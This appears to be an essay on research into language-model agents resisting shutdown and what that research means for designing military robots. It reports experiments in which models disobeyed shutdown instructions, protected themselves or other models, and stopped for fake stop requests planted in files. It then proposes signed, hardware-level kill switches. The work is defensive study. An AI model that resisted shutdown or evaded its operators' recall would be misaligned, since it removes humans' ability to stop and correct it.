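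*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models resisted shutdown in up to 97 per cent of trials, despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. By Thorstad's account, the three most capable models resisted at least 88 per cent of the time when they had no instruction to allow shutdown. Adding one cut the rate to 2 per cent for OpenAI's o3 and zero for its GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for xAI's Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent only when the model was told that shutdown took priority over everything else.

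Models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing rules, than when it was in the user's message. This is a problem for designers, who would naturally put a rule about shutdown in the system prompt.

The same research group put a language model in charge of a robot dog that patrolled a room. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that the model resisted shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. The paper also reports that explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced resistance in simulation but did not eliminate it. Ten trials are far too few to give a reliable rate, but they show that the behaviour can occur in a physical robot on patrol.

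Researchers at Google DeepMind think ambiguous instructions explain the original results. In their *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all 1,000 runs once the instructions made clear that shutdown came before the task, even when told that a newer model would replace it. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time. BlueDot, which teaches AI safety, published a one-week replication in which o4-mini resisted shutdown about 15 per cent of the time under the original instructions and never under the clearer ones. The Google DeepMind researchers call this kind of resistance an accident risk, in which neither the user nor the model intends harm, but they don't claim that their wording would work everywhere.

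A critic replied beneath their post that an agent may recognize that staying on would help with its task but still give more weight to a clear instruction. If so, its obedience wouldn't show that it had no reason to stay on. The two sides are closer than they sound. The title of Schlatter and colleagues' paper attributes shutdown resistance to incomplete tasks rather than a will to live, and an unfinished task also drives the patrol robot in Omohundro's argument. An armed robot that won't stop would still endanger nearby soldiers, even if it only needed clearer instructions.

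Newer evidence suggests that unfinished tasks aren't the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues tested 15 models in November 2026 and found self-preservation in 26.4 per cent of episodes, counting everything from open objection to obstruction. Agents cited their own fate in 37 per cent of those episodes, the task in 30 per cent and other people in 19 per cent. An agent's stated reason may not be its real one, so the researchers also compared matched scenarios. In two comparisons, agents acted against a change three to five times as often when it affected them as when it didn't.

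The agents' statements matched their actions in only 43 per cent of the cases of self-preservation. Anyone testing a robot would therefore need a log of its actions as well as its messages.

Training can reduce particular harmful behaviours. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut its model's rate of one harmful response to a threatened shutdown from 65 to 19 per cent, and that newer models rarely or never respond that way. But the company's researchers also found other worrying behaviours in its tests, so a good result on one test doesn't show that a model will behave well in other situations.

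### What carries over to weapons

Most weapons in service are not language-model agents, and these experiments provide no evidence that such weapons resist shutdown. The Phalanx gun that shot down an American aircraft in 1996 had no model of its own power supply and no way to guard it. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues more generally that a chess program's goal means nothing outside the game, so more computing power won't lead it to protect its power supply.

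That objection holds for chess programs and most missiles, but it is much weaker for a robot whose software plans movements through the world, because the robot's off switch, radio and operator are part of that world. The patrol robot's arithmetic applies when software compares future outcomes, can predict that a shutdown would change them, and can take some action that makes a shutdown less likely. A language model running a robot can meet all three conditions.

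Machine learning could produce a similar result in much simpler software. Suppose a patrol robot learns its route by trial and error, earning one point for each patrol it finishes. On the open road, operators recall it on one run in ten. In the valley, a hill blocks the radio and nobody can recall it. It finishes 90 per cent of uninterrupted patrols on either route, so its average reward is 0.81 on the road and 0.9 in the valley. Training will gradually lead the robot to choose the valley, though its software contains no concept of an operator or an off switch, and a tester would see only an unexplained preference for valleys.

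The designer can fix this by leaving recalled runs out of the score, which makes both routes worth 0.9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a more general result by Orseau and Armstrong, who showed that some learning methods can still reach the policy that would be best without interruptions, given limits on how often people interrupt. If operators mostly recall robots that are already in trouble, leaving those runs out will overstate the road's value. This mistake is fairly harmless because it keeps the robot within radio range.

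The rates from the language-model experiments don't carry over to military robots, since they come mostly from office work, mathematics and programming, but the rates in robots would probably also vary widely between models. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro showed self-preservation in 64 per cent of episodes and its newer Gemini 4 Argon in 4 per cent. An army that put such a model in a robot would have to repeat its safety tests every time it changed the model.

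An agent may also be more likely to protect itself when its mission is worthy. When Zhang and colleagues asked a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory, it showed self-preservation in 10 per cent of episodes, rising to 54 per cent when the memory also held a free clinic's only copy of some notes. Military robots often do work that other people's lives depend on, and an agent told that a platoon is relying on it might be harder to stop than one counting trucks.

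Robots in a swarm might also protect each other. Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study in which AI models acted to preserve other models. If drones did the same, an operator could order one to shut down another and it might not do so.

### Telling the operator from the enemy

A military robot has to obey its operator's stop command, as the American directive requires, but ignore an enemy's, which may look identical. In the off-switch game, a stop command is useful evidence that the robot should stop because it comes from someone whose interests the robot serves, so the same command from an enemy gives it no such reason to stop.

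In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) measured this conflict in seven language models working on software tasks. They sent some agents genuine requests to stop. They also planted stop requests in files that agents read, and stopping for these was the wrong response. With no way to check who had sent a request, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to obey only 4 per cent of the genuine requests on one set of tasks, but stopped for 26 of the 32 planted ones. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B never stopped for a planted request, but failed to obey nearly half of the genuine ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro did fairly well on both, failing to obey 6.7 per cent of the genuine requests and stopping for 5 of the 32 planted ones.

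Agents failed much less often on genuine requests when they had a tool that checked a digital signature. On the same tasks, Qwen's failure rate fell from 47.5 to 11.7 per cent, and that of Anthropic's Fable 5 fell from 23 per cent to zero. But a signature shows only who sent the order. In tests based on real conversations with software developers, agents failed to stop 1.4 per cent of the time, and about three-fifths of those failures came after the tool had confirmed that the request was genuine.

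Letting the robot judge whether an order looks suspicious is also risky. On the tasks where Qwen did worst, the most common reason agents gave for carrying on was that the order seemed suspicious, but few of the agents that gave this reason used the signature check. An agent that is allowed to reject doubtful orders may use suspicion as an excuse to finish its task.

How sure a robot should be before it obeys depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *s* be the probability that a stop command is genuine, *R* the loss if the robot obeys a fake one, and *G* the loss if it ignores a genuine one. It should obey when *sG* > (1 − *s*)*R*, which means

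*s* > *R* ÷ (*G* + *R*)

If ignoring a genuine command to stop would kill an innocent person, valued at 100, and obeying a fake one would lose only a robot, valued at 1, the robot should stop even if the chance that the command is genuine is 1 per cent. If the robot is valued at 100, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. This is the same calculation as the firing threshold, and it has the same fault of making an expensive robot harder to restrain.

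The designer can avoid much of the conflict by dividing the stop command into parts. Any plausible command, signed or not, could disable the gun, but only a signed one could make the robot drive home, open its memory or let someone rearm it. An enemy could then stop the robot from shooting by faking a command, which is tolerable if the gun protects only the robot. If the gun protects a field hospital, the command to disable it needs a signature too, because a fake one could kill patients.

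The risk of capture is a weaker reason to make a robot resist shutdown than it seems, because a captor can usually stop the robot anyway, and the robot can lock its gun and data as it shuts down. Designers can make the robot shut down safely when someone tampers with it. For an aircraft, "stop" should mean holding fire and flying to a safe landing place, because cutting the engine over a town could kill people.

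The stop mechanism also shouldn't depend on the software it stops. Chin recommends shutdown mechanisms that work whether or not the agent concludes that shutting down is appropriate. On an armed robot, a separate circuit could cut power to the trigger, and the mission software would be unable to read or change it. The circuit would check each stop command's signature and reject old messages, so that an enemy couldn't record a genuine command and replay it. Each robot would need its own key, because otherwise an enemy who captured one robot could stop them all.

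Jamming is harder to deal with, because a robot can't obey a command that never arrives. The circuit could instead cut power to the gun unless it receives a signed message every few seconds. An enemy with a jammer could then disarm the robot, but couldn't keep it shooting after its operator had told it to stop.
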